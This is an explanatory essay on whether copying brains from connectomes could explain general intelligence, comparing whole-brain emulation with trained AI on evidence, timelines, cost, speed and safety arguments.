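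Some neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the position of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no record of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of experience going back to birth.

General intelligence may be possible to explain compactly, because it is largely an ability to learn, and the rules of learning may be compressible even if the results of learning are not. But a connectome mostly records those results. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise researchers who map brains to look for large-scale anatomy and repeated circuit patterns, which genes probably determine, and to focus less on exactly which neuron connects to which.

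Trained networks are sometimes easier to understand than Lillicrap and Kording suggest. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same moment, as if a simple method had replaced the memorised examples. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives a simpler case, a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity varies in only six independent ways. Analysts can recover all six by observing how the network responds to random noise.

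These are small or artificial successes. Researchers can measure, repeat and alter everything that happens inside a large language model, and they have found many of its mechanisms, but the 2025 paper calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet agree on a framework or key concepts. A copied brain would be at least as hard to explain, and probably harder, because its basic parts are more varied.

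### What the genome cannot list

There is independent evidence that a compact description of some kind exists. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares the size of the human genome with the size of a list of the brain's connections. Naming one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the whole list would take:

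10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. A list of the brain's synapses would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. A worm's genome could specify each of the worm's roughly 7,000 synapses, but a human genome can only contain rules for growing a brain, and experience has to supply much of the rest.

Zador draws a different lesson from this than Lillicrap and Kording do. He thinks inborn rules account for most of what most animals can do. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. On his view, an explanation of intelligence would include a lot of inherited wiring that lets an animal learn certain things very quickly. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate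 ability through a genomic bottleneck*, restate the problem for artificial networks, where they can measure how much ability a small set of instructions can encode.

The genome argument sets a limit on how much information the rules contain, but a short rule is not necessarily an explanation. One of Zador's own examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. That one sentence specifies a superb player without explaining how it chooses its moves. The genome is also not short by human standards, since 6 × 10⁹ bits is 750 megabytes. Much of it has nothing to do with the brain, and the rest acts only through the chemistry of growing cells.

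### What researchers could do with a copy

One argument that copying a brain would help explain general intelligence is that researchers could run experiments on the copy that living brains do not allow. An animal can meet a task for the first time only once. Surgery that removes one circuit usually damages others, and electrodes and microscopes miss most of the neurons. In a copy, researchers could record every neuron, save the brain's state, change one thing and run it, then return to the saved state and change something else. Asimov Press describes this as combining the realism of biology with the ease of manipulating a computer model.

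Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," makes creation necessary for understanding but not sufficient, and it is doubtful that scanning and copying a brain counts as creating one. A person can photocopy a book in a foreign language without understanding it.

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024), Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has long worked towards emulation, gives a better reason to copy the whole brain. Intelligence may depend on how regions combine their methods, such as the hippocampus's way of storing an event after one exposure and the visual cortex's way of building up features. Koene argues that studying regions separately would miss this. With a copy of the circuits, researchers could follow a single thought from beginning to end and see what caused each step.

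Research on language models suggests that copied brains would make experiments faster without making it obvious which ones to do. Language model researchers already have complete recordings, saved states and unlimited reruns, and this has been their experience. Copied brains would have one advantage over language models, because researchers could compare individuals and species that evolution has tested. A circuit found in every good learner, but missing or different in poor ones, would be a reasonable place to start looking for an explanation of general intelligence.

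### An experiment on a copied mouse

Suppose a laboratory had a copy of a mouse brain that could learn new tasks as well as the original. That ability might come from a general plasticity rule in the cortex, the reward circuits that mark some outcomes as good, or the inherited layout of the wiring. Before scanning the mouse, the researchers would teach it a skill. They would then make altered versions of the copy from the same saved state and test each on the old skill and on, say, twenty unfamiliar tasks.

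| Change to the copy | Compare with | Result that would support the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the synapses in the cortex | the unaltered copy | the old skill survives, but the copy keeps nothing from the new tasks |
| Deliver reward signals at random times | the same signals at the normal times | it learns the layout of a new maze but not which way to turn for food |
| Shuffle the wiring inside the cortex and reset its strengths | the real wiring with its strengths also reset | the real wiring learns new tasks from fewer attempts |

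An altered copy could also fail for an uninteresting reason, such as a seizure, just as removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. Researchers would need to make changes of the same size elsewhere in the brain for comparison, and check that overall activity stayed normal. Even if they ruled out such reasons, the failure would show only that the missing part was necessary.

Replacing a part is more informative than removing it. If the researchers replaced the copied plasticity machinery with a one-page rule and the copy could again learn all twenty tasks, they would have a compact description that demonstrably works. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard, by which someone understands a brain region if they can describe it well enough to build a synthetic substitute.

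*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on a model of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. Its Kenyon cells carry information about a smell to output neurons that promote approach or avoidance, and dopamine weakens the synapses between these two groups of cells. The study compared the real connections with randomised ones under 200 settings for the physiology that nobody has measured. The real output wiring did better in 51% of the settings and never did worse. It did better in 88% of the 95 settings where the model learned well.

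The wiring's advantage came from which broad subtypes of Kenyon cell connect to which outputs, a simpler pattern than the full list of connections. Shuffling the connections of individual cells within a subtype made no clear difference in 97% of settings, and shuffling the inputs to the Kenyon cells made none in 99%.

Imaging of live flies suggests that their settings fall in a range where the model with the real wiring mostly fails to learn, so the model must be missing something. Anyone who tuned the model until it worked, as modellers usually do, would have ended up with settings that make the real wiring look good, and might have accepted an explanation that does not apply to flies. A copied mouse brain would have thousands of unmeasured settings, which would create many more chances to make this mistake.

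### The brain's own training signals

Adam Marblestone, co-founder of the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks connectomes could help explain general intelligence by revealing the brain's training signals, the measures of success that it learns to improve. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two, but their training signals are usually simple, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evolution may have written many such signals into the brain, for different areas and stages of development, like "a lot of Python code".

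His account builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes splits the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem provides the rewards. Different rewards would explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

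A hardwired circuit cannot contain a concept such as "respected colleague", but people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors make this possible by learning to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when something mildly alarming, such as tickling, turns out to be safe. An assessor that learns to predict the laugh gradually starts responding to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, and eventually to jokes.

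Some evidence fits this picture. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect many specialised signals to come from. Young songbirds have dopamine neurons that respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy. In flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron each send signals to a different part of the mushroom body. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* notes that simple reward and punishment learning would need only two of these parts, so the others presumably do something else. Marblestone acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated.

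In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US government for $150 million over five years to look for these signals in mammals by mapping five whole brains. The brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). Comparing their steering circuits might show which wiring is associated with which social instinct. Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops the barcoding method the project would use. The projected cost depends on the same optimistic forecasts as the $100 million estimate for a mouse brain.

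The choice of species is clever, but one brain of each would not be enough. Voles and mice differ in many ways besides pair bonding, and some differences between two brains would be specific to those individuals. The hypothalamus also relies heavily on neuropeptides, which connectomes capture poorly. A map could show that a cluster of neurons sends signals to half the cortex, and so probably provides a training signal, without showing what makes the cluster fire. The map would be most useful for choosing which cells to record in living animals.

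It is also unclear how much the brain's elaborate training signals would explain about generality, since language models have acquired a very wide range of abilities from much simpler signals. The brain's signals may instead explain why people learn from so little data and why they come to want what they do.

### Whether understanding would have to come first

Byrnes expects researchers to explain how the brain works before they can copy one, whereas the arguments above assume the copy comes first. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes two forms the code of a copied brain could take, and Byrnes thinks only the second could work. The first is an immense list, in which neuron 782,384,364 has certain properties and connects to certain other neurons. The second looks like ordinary machine-learning software, with readable learning algorithms and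 variables named "value function" or "prediction error", into which engineers load the numbers from one person's scan.

He argues mostly from cases in which neurons' behaviour made no sense until somebody knew its function. During suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin, which makes milk flow. It is easy to write a program that produces such pulses, but researchers took about twenty years to get them to emerge from a model of the cells, even though they knew what they were trying to reproduce. The explanation involved chemicals released from dendrites, which textbooks describe as the receiving end of a neuron.

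Another case is the aversion animals develop to a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. In part of the cortex, a new taste starts chemical changes that take 15 to 30 minutes to appear and last for three to eight hours. Researchers who measured only how those neurons respond to events in the previous few seconds would get data that seemed inconsistent, and would not know why.

Byrnes argues that a brain contains a great many such oddities, and that a modeller who does not know what a circuit does cannot tell which of them matter, or what to fix when the copy fails. A project would therefore have to work out the brain's algorithms to finish. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes adds that those algorithms would be enough to build a brain-like AI without copying anyone, and that somebody would presumably do so before the first copy ran. *A case that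 whole brain emulation research is net harmful* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that some parts of the brain will be much easier to model than others, so usable pieces will exist long before a complete copy.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes at length, disagrees. He argues that evolution made brains to process signals reliably, so the physical quantities that carry the signals should be fairly isolated from everything else in the cell. Engineers would then need to understand only how each kind of cell turns inputs into outputs. He cites artificial ears and eyes, which work without a theory of the whole brain. But an artificial ear sends its signals to a living brain that can adapt to the ear's faults, and a copied brain would have no other brain to adapt to its faults.

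A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes avoiding the biology altogether by filming and recording mice in an instrumented enclosure, training an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave like them, and later training a second network to predict the first one's weights from brain scans. The result could be a convincing mouse, but it would be a simulation under the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, at least until the scans constrained what happens inside. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that a human copy with gaps filled by machine learning might behave like the person for 30 seconds and then drift into something less human. The commenter's method would also replace one opaque network with another, which is a drawback for anyone seeking an explanation.

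The fly models provide evidence for both sides. Shiu and colleagues used the wiring and three short equations to predict which neurons trigger feeding, without first working out the circuit's algorithm. But when the model failed on the cell type Usnea, they could recognize the error and look for its cause because they already knew that Usnea matters for feeding.

Byrnes is probably right that a project would need a lot of functional knowledge to correct its mistakes, but it would not need a full explanation of intelligence. A laboratory could measure how a synapse changes when two cells fire within 20 milliseconds of each other, and put that rule into the copy, without knowing how billions of such changes add up to learning a language. Nobody knows how far this piecemeal approach would get. Even on Byrnes's preferred route, the algorithms would be readable but the person's beliefs and memories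 would remain what he calls "giant illegible databases of numbers". Lillicrap and Kording expect the same division.

### What connectomes have given AI so far

Neuroscience has helped AI before. Zador traces convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, partly to studies of the visual cortex, and reinforcement learning to research on how animals learn. Researchers developed those ideas decades ago by recording neurons and watching behaviour, without a complete map of the animals' brains. Marblestone concedes that the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, draws little on neuroscience.

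Finished maps of the fly connectome now let researchers build artificial networks with the same wiring. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) did this in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They grouped the synapses in the male fly map into 25.6 million connections between pairs of neurons. They kept the pattern of connections, discarded everything else, including which ones excite and which inhibit, and set the strength of each by training. One version learned to add two numbers totalling up to 100. Another learned to match short descriptions to sensations on the fly's legs, such as strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front one.

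The team also trained networks with shuffled wiring in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. The network with the real wiring got 92.8% of unseen sums right, compared with 67.9% for shuffled wiring. On the description task, the scores were 61.6% and 44.2%, where guessing would give about 17%. In a larger test, none of 20 shuffled networks matched the real one. A conventional, fully connected network with about as many adjustable numbers scored only 8.7% on the same task, though it had far fewer neurons.

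Other studies also found advantages in the real wiring. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a network based on a fly's brain learned faster than shuffled and random networks to control a simulated fly's movements. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) found that fly wiring did very well at recognising colours, shapes and numbers of objects compared with random networks that used equally little wiring.

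*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It re-examined an apparent advantage of real wiring in detecting the direction of a moving edge. The real wiring had a much lower error than a random network, 0.514 against 0.698, but both had started from values already trained on the real wiring. When both started from scratch, the difference vanished. However, Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, so an advantage that takes longer to develop would not have appeared. The stricter shuffled networks also kept about 70% of the real connections, by a rough calculation.

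Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, let simulated animals with a compressed fly brain evolve for 600 generations while they searched for food. Those with shuffled wiring became slightly better at finding food than those with the real wiring. Shuffling had sent about 10.6% of the smell sensors' output straight to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real fly, and this shortcut was useful in such a simple world. When Park shuffled only the wiring in between, the difference nearly disappeared. Adding shortcuts to the real wiring improved performance in all ten repetitions.

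| Study | Task | Comparison wiring | Training | Result for the real wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | addition | over 99% of connections changed | up to 100 passes through the examples | 25 percentage points better |
| Cho and colleagues | matching descriptions | over 99% changed | four million words and symbols | 17 points better |
| Dhiman | direction of motion | fully random, or about 30% changed | 5 or 10 steps | no advantage in accuracy |
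| Park | finding food | shuffled throughout | 600 generations | slightly worse |
| Park | finding food | sensory and motor connections kept, about 90% of the rest changed | 600 generations | about equal |

The results are compatible, because "better than shuffled wiring" is a different claim for each task and each way of shuffling. They also suggest how to explain any advantage of the real wiring. In the real fly network, 30% of connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with about 0.5% in Cho and colleagues' shuffled versions. If networks shuffled in a way that kept those pairs did as well as the real one, two-way connections would be a good candidate for what helps. Cho and colleagues propose this kind of test but have not yet run it.

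*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) examined what the wiring of a fly larva's 3,013 neurons contributes without any training. The number and strength of each neuron's connections accounted for the overall response, while the exact wiring determined where particular inputs went.

None of these networks is a competitive AI system, and the tasks are tiny by current standards. Investors are nevertheless funding brain-inspired designs. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish was valued at $2.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) identifies its founder as Thomas Reardon, who led work on Meta's Neural Band. Flourish says it aims to use less electricity than large language models do, which it could do without explaining how brains think.

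## Brain copying beside AI built by training: timing and risk

Companies built the strongest AI systems of 2026 by training networks on data, without a map of any brain. In September, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Brain copying has produced nothing comparable. Nobody has mapped a mammal's whole brain at the level of synapses, and the best fly models cannot learn.

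Trained models are still uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks. A copied person might adapt better to an unfamiliar job. But training has already produced systems that handle a very wide range of tasks, and copying has produced none.

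### When each might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has shortened its forecasts three times this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The mid-year change was slight, but the November change, in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, was much larger. All of that update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

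Forecasts put brain copying decades later than AI built by training. In his essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The dates could be ten years too early for the mouse and 20 to 50 years too early for the human, and the costs could easily be ten times higher. The estimates also depend on emulating a brain of under a million neurons, which he expects in three to eight years. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any one person.

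The difference in effort is just as large. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that those who focus specifically on it would fit in one workshop room. It puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, whereas AI now attracts hundreds of billions. Comparable spending on emulation might make it arrive many years sooner, but nobody has proposed spending that much.

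If AI outperforms every human researcher by 2028, it could also work on brain emulation, which would then probably arrive earlier than Schons's dates. Emulation would still come after that AI, but how long after is unclear.

### How much AI could shorten the work

Schons expects AI to speed up some stages enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps that each depend on the last. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, tries to quantify this. Its author used Anthropic's model Claude for many of the estimates and describes them as rough. The table combines the memo's estimates with limits from earlier stages of the process.

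| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | finding better chemicals and procedures | hours of pumping or months of soaking |
| Cutting, expanding and staining | handling by robots, checks for damage | at least several weeks of chemical preparation |
| Imaging | choosing which spots to scan slowly | about 16,000 microscope-years, on optimistic assumptions |
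| Tracing | nearly all of it | processing about 10²¹ voxels |
| Setting the model's values | choosing experiments, simulating cells | one to three months for each batch of neurons to mature |
| Testing | finding the cause of a failure | two to four months for a mouse |

Tracing would gain the most, because it is already a computing problem and software has improved quickly. Imaging would gain much less. The estimate of 16,000 microscope-years depends on LICONN's method of expanding tissue working with a newer type of light microscope that records voxels 56 times as fast. So far that microscope has worked only at resolutions too coarse for tracing. If the combination works, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year, for about $4 billion at current prices. Finishing in a month would take twelve times as many microscopes.

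The plan also divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each a millimetre wide. LICONN's thickest successful slices were 0.3 millimetres, and chemicals would take about eleven times as long to soak into the middle of a millimetre block as into the middle of one of those slices. A better AI could choose faster chemicals, but they would still need time to diffuse through the block.

The memo describes the rules of learning as the most uncertain part, because changes over hours and days depend on protein production and gene activity. To work out these rules, a laboratory could grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them, fix them after a set time and measure the molecules inside. Fixing kills the cell, so each experiment captures only one moment. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many a human emulation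 would need.

Simulating the chemistry inside a cell could replace some of these experiments. With current algorithms, a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. AI could find much better algorithms, but it has no obvious way to make a neuron mature within hours.

Most of the stages have to happen in order, because there is no point in testing a mouse copy that lacks learning rules, or in destroying a volunteer's brain before the mouse copy works. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore estimates that even with superhuman AI and about $10 billion of equipment, a human emulation would take at least six months, and more likely over a year.

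Even a year looks like a minimum. It allows for one or two rounds of mouse tests, and testing whether a mouse remembers something for three months takes three months. A cautious project would also want to succeed with a monkey before trying a human. If the first human scan missed an important molecule, the project would need another volunteer.

### From the main route to a safety plan

Brain copying once looked like a serious competitor to other kinds of AI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated it as one of the main paths to machines more intelligent than people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson assumed that brain emulations would arrive before other human-level AI and worked out what their economy would be like. He expected most emulations to be copies of a few very productive people, running much faster than humans and working long hours for subsistence wages.

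Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, cites an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to general AI. She suggests three reasons. People already know a lot about human psychology, so they could choose suitable candidates and design institutions for them in advance. Many fast copies could monitor later, less human AI. And because copies would get more thinking done per unit of computing power, they would have reason to develop careful theory before building anything with brute force.

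In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an arms race in which one of two rivals was four years ahead. If the leader's brain copies ran a thousand times faster than people, those four years would give them 4,000 years to work on safety. Salamon did not consider the copies a stable end point, since they would soon build other AI. She was least certain whether emulation could be made to come first.

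By May 2023 trained AI was advancing so fast that supporters of emulation were trying to catch up. Thirty researchers met near Oxford for Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) to consider whether a concerted effort could produce software that shared human values because it came from a human brain. The organisers set three conditions for this to work: AI must not arrive too soon, money and effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and speeding it up must not create new dangers.

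Some speakers at the meeting were very optimistic. Aurelia Song of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has scanned even a mouse's brain in that detail. David Dalrymple presented a plan for the case where advanced AI is ten years away, using expanded tissue, antibodies for the receptors, and AI to fill in missing values. Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI safety, said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

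Jacob Cannell added the condition that copying a brain must cost no more than building general AI some other way. The Foresight Institute awarded the three most popular projects $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI Neurotech BCI and WBE for AI Alignment* (2024) describes a second meeting, which brought 60 experts to Berkeley. Neither meeting produced an effort on the scale the plan required. Schons, who also began with safety in mind, now doubts that emulation can help in time.

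### Slow, expensive copies

Even if copies arrived in time, Salamon's arithmetic would work only if they ran very fast, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that they would not. A detailed brain model has to update its neurons every 100 microseconds of brain time. To run at five times human speed, the computer must finish each update in 20 microseconds, and calculating the neurons alone would take about 11. At ten times human speed it would have only 10 microseconds, too little time for the neuron calculations. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give each copy about 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000.

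More chips could raise the speed, at greater cost. At a hundred times human speed, each update would have to finish in about the time one message takes to cross the network, which the memo treats as a limit. That limit may be too strict, since CerebroSim showed that chips do not have to exchange every signal at once. Specialised hardware might also help. But a thousandfold speedup would need a very different kind of computer from any that has run a brain model.

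The cost comes mostly from memory. The memo estimates that one copy would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, because each chip can hold only a small part of the brain's synapses. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a copy would cost $40,000 an hour. If the copy ran at five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, or 40 times what a senior professional might charge. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading trained model.

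A simpler model of the neurons would make little difference. The synapses of the neocortex alone, earlier estimated to need 0.66 to 1.3 petabytes, would fill 8,000 to 16,000 of these chips. Discarding the weakest synapses might save more, but nobody has tested whether a brain model still works without them. In Hanson's economy, copies replace human workers because the copies are cheap. That would require memory to become far cheaper, which would also benefit trained AI.

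### Whether a copy could be trusted

High costs might be acceptable if copies were uniquely trustworthy. A good copy of a kind and sensible person would start with that person's values, whereas engineers have to instil values in a trained model and may fail.

The memo's author doubts that the first copies would be good enough for this. Common drugs alter mood and memory through slight changes in brain chemistry, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore behave as the original would after years on an unfamiliar drug. It could still speak fluently and recognise its friends while its judgement drifted. Qualities like judgement are the hardest to check, and they would matter to anyone choosing a copy to oversee powerful AI.

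*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have tested the model far more. The first point is weaker for a copy than for a living person, because a copy is software and researchers could record every neuron in it. However, they would have had much less practice with copies than with language models, and no earlier copies to learn from.

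A copy might still be useful as a working example of human values for researchers to study. The memo responds that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can question living people without destroying their brains. That is a good reason not to wait for emulation, but it does not show that a description of values can replace a mind that has them. The memo deliberately leaves aside what copies might offer in the longer term.

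### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Salamon and Shulman also saw a way the plan could backfire. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three would also help people build AI that resembles a brain without being a copy of one. Salamon left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* uses the term for AI that takes most of its functions from the human brain, and explains why such an AI could be worse than either a brain emulation or an AI built from scratch. Its makers may understand those functions only well enough to run them. It would lack an emulation's close copy of human values and the cleaner design that might let engineers give guarantees about an AI built from scratch.

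*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses this worry to argue against trying to copy a brain. If usable pieces of a brain model exist long before a complete copy, AI companies will have the money and skill to enlarge those pieces and train them further. The result could be very capable but lack a person's values, because those may depend on parts of the brain that nobody has copied yet.

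On this view, solving nearly all of the problem would be very good for humanity, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would do harm, and a real project would most likely end up in that range. A copied mouse would not itself be dangerous, but someone else could take the model of its cortex, make it many times larger and train it on human tasks.

A project might try to avoid this by leaving out the slow changes through which neurons learn. The essay argues that a copy which stays lifelike for only a minute would be about as useful as existing language models. The ability to learn is what makes a copy valuable and what an AI company would most want to take. A project could also try to keep its work secret, but the secrecy would have to last for many years and cover a large number of specialists.

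The argument is convincing about the order of events, since partial models always come first, as they have for the worm and the fly, but it is less convincing about the size of the harm. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI and the money would be a small part of neuroscience spending. The essay's counterargument is that neuroscience has contributed little because it has not got very far. The field's average past contribution is a fair guide to the effect of a small grant today, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a project that had nearly succeeded.

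Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two. He agrees that a project aiming at complete human emulation would probably do harm, but he supports mapping whole brains. He thinks a connectome would add little to what thousands of studies have found about the cortex, but would help researchers choose which steering circuits to study. The steering circuits contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and he estimates that laboratories characterise about ten a year, so characterising them all would take centuries.

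His distinction usefully separates wiring from learning rules, but it also leaves emulation with a problem. A project most needs to discover the learning rules, so the work that would do most to make a human copy possible is also the most likely to help somebody build a different kind of AI.

### If AI development pauses or stalls

If trained AI keeps improving at its present rate, emulation has little chance to help and would be less useful to companies that might misuse it. Its possible benefits and risks both matter much more if trained AI stops improving for years, either because governments stop it or because its methods no longer produce gains.

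A government-imposed pause is the one case in which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* thinks emulation might matter. Suppose the pause has the same chance, h, of collapsing in any month, and an emulation takes T months to build. Finishing a short time Δ earlier helps only if the pause would have collapsed during that time. The probability of this is about:

hΔe^(−hT)

It is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo's guess is that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives at most 0.9%, and it uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that countries could agree on a pause if so, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if the emulations arrived in time. Multiplying these gives a risk reduction of three in a million.

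Every input is a guess, and the result is proportional to each one. Raising both of the 10% chances to 50% would make the result 25 times larger, though still less than one in ten thousand. The 0.3 months may be the input most open to challenge. It is based on the assumption that advanced AI would quickly redo most of the work people do now, so a pause that also restricted the use of AI in research would make early work more valuable.

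A pause would also increase the danger of leaks. If governments stopped companies from training stronger models, a nearly complete brain emulation could become one of the few remaining sources of new AI methods. An exception for emulation research would therefore weaken the pause unless somebody controlled access to that research's learning models.

The other possibility is that training stops working. Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, made this case in June 2024, using an argument by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner expected the effective computing power behind AI, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, to grow about 100,000-fold in four years. That growth depends on one-off gains, such as chips designed for AI and budgets that rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and budgets cannot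 keep rising like that for long. If a computing cluster costing up to a trillion dollars does not produce general AI, Koene argues, enlarging it further will not be worth the money. Progress would then depend on new ideas, and the brain is an obvious place to look for them.

Koene expected it to be clear within a few years whether trained AI would stall. So far the evidence is against a stall, but a hedge against an unlikely event can still be worth buying if it is cheap. A human emulation would be expensive, though Schons thinks that about $100 million could pay for an industrial effort on insects or young fish, including studies of how their neurons learn. If trained AI did stall, researchers would have years to decide whether to go further.

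The argument for pursuing this research as a hedge and the argument that it is harmful both rest on the prediction that knowledge of the brain could restart progress in AI after other methods had failed. Koene regards that as a reason to begin now, but someone who thinks a stall would give people badly needed time to make AI safe would see it as a reason to hold off.
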